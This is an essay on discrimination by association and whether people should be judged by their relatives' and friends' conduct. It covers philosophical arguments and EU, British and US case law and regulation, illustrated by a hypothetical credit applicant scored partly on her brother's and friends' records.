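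### Beliefs that wrong a person

The philosopher Basu argues in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In her main example, Mark has been sober for eight months when a visiting speaker spills wine on his sleeve. His partner Maria smells it and concludes that he is drinking again. Basu thinks Maria owes him an apology even though her evidence is good, because their relationship entitles him to expect better of her.

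Basu holds that true beliefs can wrong people too. She points out that people resent Sherlock Holmes even when his deductions are correct and trivial, and suggests this is because he treats everyone as an object to study, predict and manage. A bank using a credit model treats applicants almost entirely this way. On this view, the bank might wrong Ruth just by concluding from Daniel's default that she is a bad risk, even if it then approved her loan.

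In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre reject the idea that a belief can wrong someone. One objection concerns an account by Basu and Schroeder, which relies partly on moral encroachment, the view that higher moral stakes raise the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief. Suppose Maria never quite believes that Mark is drinking, but her estimate of the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Mark would presumably still be hurt, yet Maria has formed no belief to which the higher standard could apply. The objection matters for lending because credit scores are usually probability estimates. If Daniel's default leads a bank to raise Ruth's estimated risk from 4% to 6%, the bank need not believe that she will default.

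Enoch and Spectre accept that things close to a belief can wrong people, such as failing to hear someone's explanation or to look for more evidence. This seems to cover what is plausible in Ruth's complaint. If a model infers that she is in debt from her transfers marked "for the collectors", the bank should ask her about them before it decides.

Basu's argument is also more convincing about partners and friends than about banks. She accepts that treating people as objects to predict is sometimes acceptable, and that people may even invite it. A loan applicant asks the bank to predict whether she will repay. The applicant may not be inviting the bank to investigate her brother, but that is an objection to how far the bank inquires, not to its predicting her behavior.

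### Every prediction generalizes

The hardest objection to this view is that nobody can be judged purely on their own record. Suppose 970 of 1,000 past borrowers with records like Ruth's repaid their loans. The bank trusts her because of those 970 people, although she could be like the other 30. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes profiling, by people or computers, as a universal feature of human thought. It gives the example of an ambitious young woman who asks an employer not to judge her by the career breaks that other women take. But if the employer looked at her degree instead, it would still be relying on how other graduates had performed.

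One reply is that the two predictions put Ruth in a group for different reasons. She belongs to the group of reliable borrowers because she made 72 monthly payments, and to the group of defaulters' siblings because Daniel stopped paying. Both predictions use statistics about strangers, but she could have changed only the first by acting differently.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify a rule that using a person's own record is fair and using anything else is not. Ruth's record also contains facts she didn't choose, such as her salary, which her employer could cut. It might one day include a payment she missed because she was in hospital. Anyone who relies on the control argument would have to object to using these facts too, or explain why they are acceptable when Daniel's default is not.

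Eidelson can accept the objection, since he never claimed that respect rules out generalizing. So I think the respect argument holds up best in lending, though it doesn't fully support the claim that people should answer only for themselves. It requires the bank to look for evidence of Ruth's own choices and give that evidence priority, but it doesn't forbid every use of Daniel's default. The desert argument can support a complete ban, but mainly on punishing people for what their associates did.

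A 12-point associate penalty would be hard to defend on the respect view, because her 72 payments are direct evidence of whether she will repay and Daniel's default is only indirect evidence. The same penalty might have been defensible when she was 22, if sibling defaults do predict repayment and the bank had first asked about her rent.

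## European and British law on discrimination by association

Discrimination law is much narrower than the principle that people should answer only for themselves. It rests on the view that using a protected characteristic against someone is wrong, whoever has the characteristic. Part of the reason is practical. If employers could freely penalize the parents of disabled children, the children would suffer too, and a law that protected only disabled workers would not prevent that.

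### Coleman and direct discrimination

Ms Coleman was a legal secretary at a British law firm. In 2002 she had a son with serious breathing problems and became his main carer. She said that the firm refused her the flexible hours it gave parents of non-disabled children, that people there called her lazy when she asked for time off to look after him, and that the firm threatened to dismiss her if she was late again. She left in 2005 and brought a claim. The employment tribunal asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether the EU's employment equality directive protected someone who was not disabled herself.

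In *S. Coleman v Attridge Law and Steve Law* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's employment equality directive protects employees who are treated worse because of their child's disability. The British government and several others had argued that only disabled people could rely on the directive, because some of its duties, such as adapting a workplace, concern only them. The court answered that equal treatment applies "not to a particular category of person but by reference to the grounds" in the directive. It reasoned that disability was the reason for the treatment Coleman described, and that the directive would lose much of its effect if she had no claim.

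The judges assumed her account was true because the tribunal had not yet heard the evidence. Their ruling describes an employee who is the child's primary carer, so it doesn't settle whether a sister or a friend could claim, although their reasoning about grounds doesn't depend on how close the two people are. The directive covers only the grounds it lists. The judges recalled an earlier case in which a worker dismissed only for being ill fell outside the directive, and a brother's debts would fall outside it for the same reason.

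### CHEZ and indirect discrimination

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ put the district's meters on pylons at a height of six to seven metres, while elsewhere it installed them at 1.7 metres. The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. Nikolova, who is not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter and suspected that the company was overcharging her.

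In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could rely on the race equality directive because she and her Roma neighbours were both disadvantaged by electricity meters placed out of reach. She did not need a family tie to them, and had none, so the term "association" describes the legal requirement only loosely.

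The judges left it to the Bulgarian court to decide whether this was direct discrimination, but told it what to consider. CHEZ used the high pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma. According to Bulgaria's equality commission, CHEZ had said in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering. CHEZ offered no evidence of the tampering and called it common knowledge.

Even if ethnicity had played no part in CHEZ's decision, the practice would be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. Preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim. But CHEZ had to prove how much tampering there was and why the risk continued, and it could not justify the practice if a less restrictive measure would work. EU Law Analysis' *When all people in district are victims* (2015), a post by Nikolova's counsel, reports that another supplier had put meters at normal height in a mainly Roma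 district and that customers there paid 95% of charges. The figure comes from one side of the dispute, but it is the kind of evidence that would show that putting meters on pylons was unnecessary.

Finally, the harm had to be proportionate to the aim. The judges noted that most residents had apparently done nothing unlawful and could not be "held accountable for such acts caused by third parties". This is close to the principle that people should answer only for themselves, but the judges treated it as one factor in assessing a practice that already disadvantaged an ethnic group, not as a free-standing right. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court gave judgment.

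### Carers and rigid rules

G.L. supervised an underground station in Italy, where staff worked rotating shifts. Her severely disabled son had a care programme at a fixed time every afternoon, so she asked for a permanent morning shift. Her employer gave her better hours provisionally but would not make them permanent. She objected to a general rule that was harder for her to follow because of her son's needs, whereas Coleman had complained that her employer singled her out.

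The Court of Justice of the European Union's *G.L. v AB SpA* (2025), known as *Bervidi*, extended the employment directive to this kind of claim. The ruling also requires employers to make reasonable accommodation, such as changed hours, for an employee who provides the care a disabled child needs, unless the burden on the employer is disproportionate. The Italian court had to decide whether a permanent morning shift would be a disproportionate burden.

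Spinoy (2026), in *Bervidi*, points out that the second part looks like a change of position, because *Coleman* had described accommodation as a duty towards disabled people only. The judges explained that in 2008 nobody had asked them about accommodation for carers, and neither the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights nor the UN disability convention yet bound the EU. The ruling could matter for hiring software. A system that gave applicants fewer points for being unavailable in the evenings would put parents like G.L. at a disadvantage even if it had no information about their children.

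The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states, reached a similar result in *Guberina v. Croatia* (2016, available in the BAILII database of judgments). Guberina had sold a third-floor flat without a lift and bought a house that suited his severely disabled son. Croatia exempted buyers from a property tax if their old home did not meet their family's needs. The tax office refused him the exemption because the flat was large enough and had electricity and water.

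The European Court of Human Rights found discrimination because officials had treated the father like any other buyer and ignored his disabled son's needs. The government argued that the law left its officials no discretion. The court considered this close to an admission that nobody could take the effect on his family into account. A public body that used a fixed scoring formula could expect the same response if it argued that the formula had no field for a disabled child.

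### The British Equality Act

Section 13 of the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic". In *British Airways PLC v Rollett and ors* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal drew attention to the word "a", which means that the characteristic must be a reason for the treatment but the claimant need not have it. Britain's older disability law had referred to "the disabled person's disability", which is why Coleman had to rely on EU law. Older race law already had the broader wording, and in *Showboat v Owens* (1984) a white manager won a race discrimination claim after his employer dismissed him for refusing to turn away young black customers.

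The words "because of" in section 13 require a causal link. A British bank that refuses Ruth because Daniel is disabled can't defend itself by showing that disabled people's siblings default more often. But section 13 doesn't help her if the bank refuses her because of his default, even if he defaulted because he lost his job through disability, since the reason for the refusal would be the debt. Section 15 covers the consequences of a disability, but only for the disabled person.

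The Legal Action Group's *Introduction and statutory machinery* explains that marriage counts as a protected characteristic only in relation to work. If Daniel were Ruth's husband, the Act would not stop a lender from treating her worse for being married to him.

Section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, on indirect discrimination, refers to a protected characteristic "of B's", where B is the claimant, so it seems to exclude people like Nikolova. Section 19A, in force since 1 January 2024, covers them. A claimant without the characteristic can succeed if a rule puts people who have it at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at "substantively the same disadvantage", and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. DLA Piper's *Changes to the Equality Act with effect from 1 January 2024* (2024) describes the amendments as writing the effect of EU rulings into British law.

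In the British Airways case, a man with caring responsibilities complained that the airline's new cabin crew schedules put him at the same disadvantage as women with such responsibilities. A British woman who commuted from Chamonix said she shared the disadvantage of foreign colleagues who lived abroad. The tribunal held that even the older section 19 allowed claims from people who shared a group's disadvantage but not its protected characteristic. It did not decide whether the schedules were justified.

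British carers still have fewer rights than G.L., the claimant in *Bervidi*. *Following up Follows* (Green, 2024) cites *Hainsworth v Ministry of Defence*, a 2014 decision in which the Court of Appeal held that the mother of a disabled child could not claim reasonable adjustments for herself. *Bervidi* came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

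### What a claimant would have to show about a score

Suppose a British lender uses the formula by Wei and colleagues and rejects anyone who scores below −0.5. Ruth has a signal of 0 and a thin file (c = 1). Her eight friends have an average signal of −1, and most of them belong to Leila's ethnic group, though Ruth does not. Her score is −0.8, so the lender rejects her.

Ruth would first look for direct discrimination. If the lender used her friends' ethnicity, or chose the formula to avoid lending to that ethnic group, a protected characteristic would be a reason for the rejection, and greater accuracy could not justify it. Renaming the variable would not help the lender, because under *CHEZ* a criterion equivalent to a protected characteristic is not neutral. Friends' repayment records are correlated with ethnicity in this example but not equivalent to it, so she would probably have to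 argue indirect discrimination.

For that, Ruth needs evidence about groups. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants whose own records are good enough for a loan, 200 belong to Leila's ethnic group. Their friends' scores push 60 of those 200 (30%) below the cut-off, along with 80 of the other 800 (10%). More people outside the group lose a loan, but the group's members are three times as likely to lose one. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires only that the disadvantage fall particularly on the protected group, not that it be especially serious. British law also doesn't require a claimant to explain why a group is disadvantaged, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal noted in quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision, so Ruth doesn't have to show why the group's friends have worse records. This helps when nobody can say why a model produces a pattern.

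Next, she must show that the rule harmed her in the same way. It did, because without her friends she would have scored 0 and got the loan. If her own signal had been −3, she would have been refused either way, and the lender could answer that her friends made no difference.

Ruth can't calculate any of this without the lender's data. The EU directives partly address the problem by shifting the burden of proof once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. National courts must also ensure that a company's refusal to disclose information doesn't defeat the directives' purpose. But Ruth would first need a reason to suspect that her friends' records affected the decision, and a rejection letter may not give her one.

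The lender could then try to justify the score. Avoiding losses on bad loans is surely a legitimate aim. It would be harder to prove that friends' records improve predictions enough to matter and that no less harmful method would work. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues found that contacts' arrears added nothing once a model included the applicant's own phone behaviour. A lender with similar data would struggle to show that it needed the friends' records. A lender would have a better case if it had tested rent payments and phone use, found that neither worked, and given friends' records a small weight.

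A rule about co-signers should be easier to defend, even if it affects one ethnic group more, because a co-signer's finances are directly relevant to the loan. A court might also be more lenient with a lender because the meters in *CHEZ* publicly stigmatized a whole district and were installed regardless of individual conduct, whereas a credit score is private and can include the applicant's own record. Ruth could reply that her friends make up 80% of her score.

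Indirect discrimination requires a "provision, criterion or practice", which complicates claims about language models. A lender that runs every application through the same model probably has a practice. But if a sentence about one applicant's brother affected the model's output and similar sentences in other files did not, the practice would be harder to identify.

### Affinity profiling

Wachter applies discrimination by association to affinity profiling, which groups people by their assumed interests instead of their known personal traits. In *Algorithmic bias within online behavioural advertising means public could be missing out* (2019), Wachter gives the example of an advertiser who withholds a job advert from readers of *Cosmopolitan* and denies being prejudiced against women. Someone might also miss an advert because they seem interested in the LGBTQ movement, whatever their own sexual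 orientation.

Wachter argues that the law should protect people whom a company treats worse because of their assumed relationship with a protected group. This is her answer to the argument that being interested in a group is different from belonging to it. A man wrongly profiled as a woman could then complain about paying a higher price, and a gay applicant could complain without having to tell a court that he is gay. *CHEZ* supports this reading, since Nikolova shared her neighbours' disadvantage without sharing their ethnicity. But for direct discrimination, the protected characteristic must still be a reason for the treatment, so an interest in jazz would not be enough by itself.

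Wachter identifies a gap in EU equality law, which covers different areas of life for different characteristics. The race directive applies to goods and services, which Wachter reads as including financial services. The directive in *Coleman* and *Bervidi* covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. So if a bank refused Ruth a loan because her brother was disabled, neither ruling would help her, and she would have to rely on national law. Britain's Equality Act would protect her because it also covers disability in services.

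Profiling might also sort people into groups that the law does not protect, such as dog owners or people who take a certain bus to work. Treating such a group worse can break the law only if the group overlaps enough with a protected one. People may also not know that they were denied an advert or a better price, so Wachter recommends regular bias testing and greater transparency, including letting people see and correct what companies infer about them.

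### The bans in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI whether or not they involve a protected characteristic. Two of its bans, which have both applied since 2 February 2025, could cover the use of information about a person's relatives and associates.

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act bans social scoring. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) quotes the ban as covering AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The score must also lead to harmful treatment that is either unrelated to the context in which the data arose, or unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. If a landlord rejected Ruth over a score that combined her friendships, her posts and her attendance at protests, the case might meet both conditions.

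The ban does not cover ordinary credit scoring, which Górski distinguishes because it analyses financial flows. A lender that scored people by their online friends would come closer to breaching the ban, because it would use data from social life to refuse a loan, much as the ban describes. The lender could reply that friends' debts are financial information and therefore relevant to lending. The wording allows both arguments, and a regulator would probably look at how well the score predicted repayment.

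Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Suppose police software rated Ruth a likely offender because of her age, her address and her brother's conviction. The ban would probably cover this, because nothing in the rating concerns a crime she might have been involved in. The ban does not apply when a system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity, such as camera footage of Ruth at a burglary. In that case, her brother's conviction could still influence the software's output. The word "solely" also leaves unclear how much other information takes a system outside the ban.

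### What remains lawful

Neither the directives nor the Equality Act lists debt, a criminal record or kinship with a particular person as a protected characteristic. A British lender that reduced Ruth's chances by 12 percentage points because of Daniel's default would therefore be discriminating unlawfully only if the practice put a protected group at a disadvantage without justification. The same is true of an employer who rejected her because he had been to prison.

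Other laws may still stop them. Górski quotes Article 18(3) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which requires consumer lenders to use relevant, necessary and proportionate information about the consumer's own income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It also excludes social networks as a source. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Daniel's default hardly counts as one of Ruth's financial circumstances, though the $200 she sends him each month does. The directive protects her from the bank more directly than discrimination law does, but it wouldn't help her with an employer.

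Public bodies must also comply with Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids discrimination on grounds that include "other status". Its list of grounds is therefore open, unlike those in the EU directives. In *Guberina*, the European Court of Human Rights said that Article 14 also covers unfavourable treatment based on another person's status. If a tax office penalized Ruth for Daniel's conviction, she could argue that being an offender's sister is a status and that the state must justify treating her differently. She would also have to connect the case to another Convention right, such as property or family life.

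To bring a discrimination claim against a private employer, she would need to find a pattern. If police arrest and convict people from one ethnic group more often, a policy of rejecting offenders' relatives will exclude more applicants from that group, and the employer will have to justify it. If a hiring manager or a language model marks down only her application because of Daniel's conviction, she probably has no claim.

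## American law on discrimination by association

The United States has separate statutes for employment, credit and housing, and they treat associates differently. Federal law expressly forbids an employer to reject Ruth because Daniel is disabled. A federal credit regulation forbids a lender to refuse her because of her friends' race. But if Ruth lived with Daniel in public housing, the housing authority could evict her for his drug offence even if she knew nothing about it.

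### Interracial relationships at work

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual because of "such individual's" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This wording raises the same problem as the older British disability law that did not cover Coleman. If an employer dismisses a white man because his wife is Black, the reason seems to be her race, not his.

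American courts at first disagreed about claims of discrimination by association. In 1973 a federal court in Alabama dismissed the claim of a white man who had lost his job for associating with Black colleagues, because he had not alleged harm based on his own race. Two years later a New York court allowed a claim by a white woman, Whitney, who said that her employer had fired her over a friendship with a Black man. The court reasoned that if the employer objected to a white woman socializing with a Black man, her race was as much a factor as his.

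The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted the New York view in *Parr v. Woodmen of the World Life Insurance Company* (1986). Don Parr, a white insurance salesman, said a Woodmen manager told him that he would probably get the job and that the company did not hire Black people or sell to them. According to Parr, the manager advised against hiring him after learning that his wife was Black. The court held that anyone who alleges discrimination over an interracial marriage is, by definition, alleging discrimination because of their own race.

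Woodmen argued that Parr's own race made no difference, because if it refused all Black applicants, it would have refused him had he been Black too. The judges answered that it would be "folly" to reject his claim on the ground that the company would also have discriminated against someone else. This is surely the right result, but it doesn't fit the own-race theory very well.

Suppose hiring software recommends 80 of 100 white applicants with white wives, but only 60 of 100 if the applicant, the wife or both are Black. A white applicant's chance of being recommended is then 20 percentage points lower if his wife is Black. If the wife is Black, the applicant's own race makes no difference, as Woodmen argued. Under a theory based on the associate's trait, this is directly discrimination, because the wife's race alone lowers the white applicant's chances. Under the own-race theory, it has to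 be described as a penalty for a mixed marriage, although the software treats Black couples just as badly.

The law firm Marshall Dennehey's *Discrimination against an individual for a child's interracial relationship* describes a case that extends the own-race theory further. A maintenance technician said that his employer, who was also his landlord, ended his job and his lease because it objected to his Black son being in the building with a white girlfriend. The court declined to rule for the employer without a trial. Because the interracial relationship was the son's, connecting the dismissal to the father's own race takes an extra step.

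Courts have nevertheless kept the own-race theory. In *Holcomb v. Iona College*, a white assistant basketball coach said that the college had dismissed him because his wife was Black (Claims Journal, *Court*, 2008). The college also dismissed a Black assistant coach. The appeals court held that when an employer disapproves of an interracial association, "the employee suffers discrimination because of the employee's own race" (quoted in CCBJ, *Interracial Marriage Supports Title VII Association Claim*). The college denied that the marriage played any part, but the judges found enough evidence for the claim to continue (IRMI, *Associational Discrimination Claims a Growing Concern for Employers*).

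*Barrett v. Whirlpool* (2009) extended this protection to friendships at work. White employees at a Tennessee factory said colleagues had harassed them for being friendly with Black co-workers. The appeals court held that Title VII could protect them regardless of how close the friendships were. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, also refers to both marriage and association in *Facts about Race/Color Discrimination*.

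Zatz, in *Beyond the Zero-Sum Game*, proposes a different basis for such claims. He discusses white male police officers in Richmond, Virginia, who joined Black and female colleagues in complaining about a racist and sexist commander. The men said they were harassed and transferred as a result. A court let the women's claims proceed but dismissed the men's because the workplace was biased in the men's favour. Zatz argues that the men were punished for breaking a stereotype of how white men should behave, which makes their own race and sex central to the case.

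Zatz's theory explains well why a boss might punish white men for siding with Black colleagues. It is harder to apply to a language model that rates an applicant lower after reading his wife's name. The rating may not reflect any expectation about how white men should behave, and *Holcomb* also refers to an employer's disapproval. A court could still find that race caused the lower rating, but the associate-trait theory would describe what happened more simply.

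Parr ultimately lost his case. In *Parr v. Woodmen of the World Life Ins. Soc* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia found that he had never submitted an application and had gone to the interview to create grounds for a lawsuit. It added that a "test" plaintiff who doesn't want the job suffers no harm from a refusal. On that reasoning, a researcher who sent invented applications to an employer's software might prove that it penalizes interracial couples but could not claim damages for being denied the job.

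### Disabled relatives and family illness

The association clause of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids employers to deny a qualified person a job or benefits because of the "known disability" of someone with whom that person is known to have a relationship or association. A mother like Coleman could therefore rely on the clause without having to argue that she suffered because of a trait of her own.

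The best-known interpretation of the clause is *Larimer v. International Business Machines* (2004). Larimer, an IBM salesman, lost his job soon after his premature twin daughters came home from hospital. Judge Posner, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, described three situations that the clause covers. A model could make an inference that matches each one:

- Expense: a worker's wife has a costly illness, the employer's health plan covers her, and the employer dismisses the worker to save money. A hiring model might lower an applicant's rating after reading that his daughter needs dialysis, because it expects high insurance costs.
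- Disability by association: the employer fears that the worker has caught a partner's infection, such as HIV, or will develop a relative's genetic illness. A model might make this inference from an applicant's post about her mother's Huntington's disease.
- Distraction: the worker is somewhat inattentive because a disabled child or spouse needs care, but can still do the job without special arrangements. A model might see a career break spent caring for a disabled son and predict frequent absences.

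Larimer lost because no evidence showed that IBM had dismissed him over the cost of the twins' care, that anyone expected him to develop their condition, or that looking after them had distracted him.

The nurse in *Dewitt v. Proctor Hospital* (2008) had stronger evidence of the first situation. Her employer paid much of its staff's medical costs itself, and her supervisor had asked whether she had considered hospice care for her husband, who had cancer. The same appeals court let her claim go to trial.

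The distraction category gives carers limited protection. The ADA gives disabled workers a right to reasonable accommodation, but it does not extend that right to workers whose relatives are disabled. An employer may not assume that a mother will be unreliable because her son is disabled, but it may hold her to its normal hours even if she needs different ones. G.L., the Italian station supervisor in *Bervidi*, would therefore probably have lost under the ADA.

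The word "known" could also be hard to apply. If an applicant mentions her son's epilepsy in a cover letter, the employer has the information. But a model might infer the epilepsy from a charity run on her CV and give the hiring manager only a low score. The manager would know nothing about the son, and a court would have to decide whether the model's inference counts as the employer's knowledge. If courts held that such inferences never count, employers would benefit from not asking how their software works.

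The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 also prohibits some discrimination based on a relative's health, and the relative's condition need not be a disability. Employers may not use genetic information, which the act defines to include diseases in a worker's relatives up to the fourth degree, such as first cousins once removed. If Ruth's aunt had breast cancer, an employer could not use that to predict Ruth's own health. With limited exceptions, employers also may not ask for family medical history, so an AI interviewer should not ask about it either.

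The Act's main provisions concern employment and health insurance, so a life insurer can ask about family illness unless state law prevents it. The Act also excludes disparate-impact claims. It prohibits an employer from rejecting Ruth because of her aunt's cancer, but not from using a neutral rule that happens to exclude more people with a family history of cancer.

### Retaliation through a fiancé

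Title VII also forbids employers to retaliate against workers who complain of discrimination. In *Thompson v. North American Stainless* (2011), Miriam Regalado had filed a sex discrimination charge against her employer. Three weeks after the company learned of the charge, it fired her fiancé, Eric Thompson, who also worked there but had not complained himself.

The Supreme Court held that, if these facts were true, the company had broken the law and Thompson could sue. A reasonable worker might well decide not to complain if her fiancé would be fired for it. The justices declined to list which relationships count, but said that firing a close relative would almost always be serious enough and that a mild reprisal against an acquaintance almost never would.

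They also stressed that the company hurt Thompson in order to punish Regalado. Suppose Daniel once filed a discrimination charge against a company where Ruth now applies for a job. If a manager tells the hiring software to mark down Daniel's relatives, Ruth's case resembles Thompson's. If the software marks her down unprompted because it predicts that she will also complain, nobody may have meant to punish Daniel, and it is less clear that she could sue. But in both cases, other workers with siblings in the same industry would have the same reason not to complain about discrimination.

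### Associates in credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or use their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B and publishes official comments interpreting it.

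Comment 2(z)-1, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, extends the first seven of these grounds to the people an applicant associates with. None of its examples requires a family tie. A lender may not refuse a loan to someone because they have personal or business dealings with members of a certain religion, to a landlord because of the national origin of the building's tenants, or to a home buyer because of the race of the neighbours.

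The Act's text supports this comment better than Title VII's text supports the cases on interracial marriage. Title VII refers to "such individual's" race, whereas the Act forbids discrimination against an applicant on the basis of race, without specifying whose. A court could therefore accept the associate-trait theory in credit cases without the reasoning that the court needed in Parr.

Regulation B also restricts what goes into a credit score. Under its official comments, the statistically validated scoring systems it recognizes still may not use any prohibited ground except age as a variable. A lender therefore could not include the number of Ruth's Muslim friends in such a score, but defaults among her friends are not a prohibited ground.

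According to the comments, scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, and the risk of unequal treatment arises when a lender combines such a system with individual discretion. A language model that reads Ruth's remarks about her brother seems closer to individual discretion than to a fixed formula, even though it is automated.

Regulation B also generally bars a lender from asking about an applicant's spouse, and from considering information that the regulation bars it from obtaining. There are exceptions, such as when the spouse will be liable for the debt, the applicant relies on the spouse's income, or the couple live in a state where spouses share property and debts. No similar rule covers siblings. An AI agent can therefore ask about the debts of Ruth's brother, Daniel, but it might break Regulation B by asking about them if he were her husband.

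The credit statute's list does not include disability, so comment 2(z)-1 would not help Ruth if a bank refused her because Daniel is disabled. She would probably rely on another part of the ADA, which covers businesses open to the public, including banks, and has its own association clause. People who sue privately under that part can get a court order but generally not damages.

### The end of the effects test

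Regulation B also used to cover indirect discrimination, through the effects test. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the old official comment, which applied the test to neutral practices with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. A lender could defend such a practice if it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

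The score that rejected 30% of otherwise acceptable applicants from Leila's ethnic group and 10% of those from other groups could have been challenged under that test. The lender would have had to explain why it needed friends' repayment records, even without proof that it wanted to exclude her group.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test, on the grounds that the Act does not provide for one. The rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. Under the regulation, neutral criteria are now unlawful only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those characteristics.

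Leila would therefore need evidence of intent. An email proposing to use friends' records to keep her ethnic group out would be enough. Intent would be much harder to prove if the lender had used a model that selected whichever variables best predicted default. The model might rely heavily on friends' records without anyone at the lender intending it, and the lender might not know.

The lender might notice the 30% and 10% figures later and keep the score because it is profitable. This case is harder because a lender can know about a disparity without wanting it. Lenders asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone don't prove intentional discrimination, but the agency left the question to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may estimate applicants' race to check their own systems for disparities.

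The rule doesn't amend comment 2(z)-1, so a lender still can't refuse Ruth because of her friends' ethnicity. Lenders must also still tell applicants about a refusal and the main reasons for it. If those reasons include her contacts' debts, Ruth may at least learn that the lender used them.

The CFPB based the change mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Title VII forbids employers to treat workers in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" their status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. The Supreme Court has treated such phrases as a sign that a law covers effects as well as motives. The credit statute has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which originally wrote Regulation B, adopted the effects test in 1977 based on congressional committee reports.

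Opponents argue that the Supreme Court has not always required such a phrase. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans, though that section has no wording about effects. The CFPB answers that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit statute has nothing similar.

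Opponents also point out that punitive damages under the credit statute depend partly on the extent to which a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that this wording could refer to degrees of intent. A simpler reply would be that a lender can break the Act's notice rules by accident.

According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit statute without closely analysing its text, and two others have assumed, without deciding, that such claims are possible. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a borrower can still argue that the statute allows these claims, whatever Regulation B now provides. But the borrower would have to persuade a judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

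By early December 2026, no court had decided whether the rule is lawful. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May, arguing among other things that the rule raises the risk of harm from lenders' algorithms. According to the blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority there may well agree with the CFPB.

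*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit, in Massachusetts, on 29 October.

### Where disparate-impact claims remain

Federal law now offers little protection against unintended disparities in car loans like Ruth's. If she were applying for a mortgage or borrowing against a home, the Fair Housing Act would still allow disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed repealing its regulation on such claims, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Act.

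For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, state law matters most. NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the CFPB rule, lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Two borrowers with the same friends and the same score could therefore have different rights in different states.

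The older civil rights statutes that helped Parr don't allow disparate-impact claims, because they require proof of intentional discrimination. In employment, Title VII itself still allows such claims, and an employer must show that a policy with a disparate impact is related to the job and necessary for the business.

Workers and borrowers who bring disparate-impact claims will probably have to sue without the federal government's help. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever they could. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026. Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for federal enforcement when a model makes the decisions, because a regulator can demand the records of thousands of refusals and an applicant sees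 only one.

### Evicting tenants for someone else's offence

Congress has authorized public housing authorities to penalize tenants for the conduct of their relatives and associates. A federal statute requires public housing leases to allow eviction for drug-related crime by the tenant, a household member, a guest or another person under the tenant's control. In the 1990s the housing authority in Oakland, California, began eviction proceedings against four elderly tenants under such leases. The grandsons of two of them had allegedly smoked marijuana in the car park. Another tenant, Pearlie Rucker, lived with a mentally disabled daughter whom police had found with cocaine three blocks away.

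The tenants said they had not known about the drugs. In *Department of Housing and Urban Development v. Rucker* (2002), the Supreme Court held unanimously that their lack of knowledge did not matter. The statute covers "any" drug-related criminal activity by the people it lists and makes no exception for unaware tenants. The justices thought Congress could reasonably want strict liability, because it deters drug crime and saves landlords from having to prove what a tenant knew.

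They also rejected the argument that this violated the Constitution by punishing innocent people. They reasoned that the government was acting as a landlord enforcing its lease, not punishing a crime. A lender makes a similar distinction when it calls a higher interest rate a price rather than a penalty. The distinction is less convincing for eviction, because losing a home is a severe burden and the policy was partly meant to make tenants police their families.

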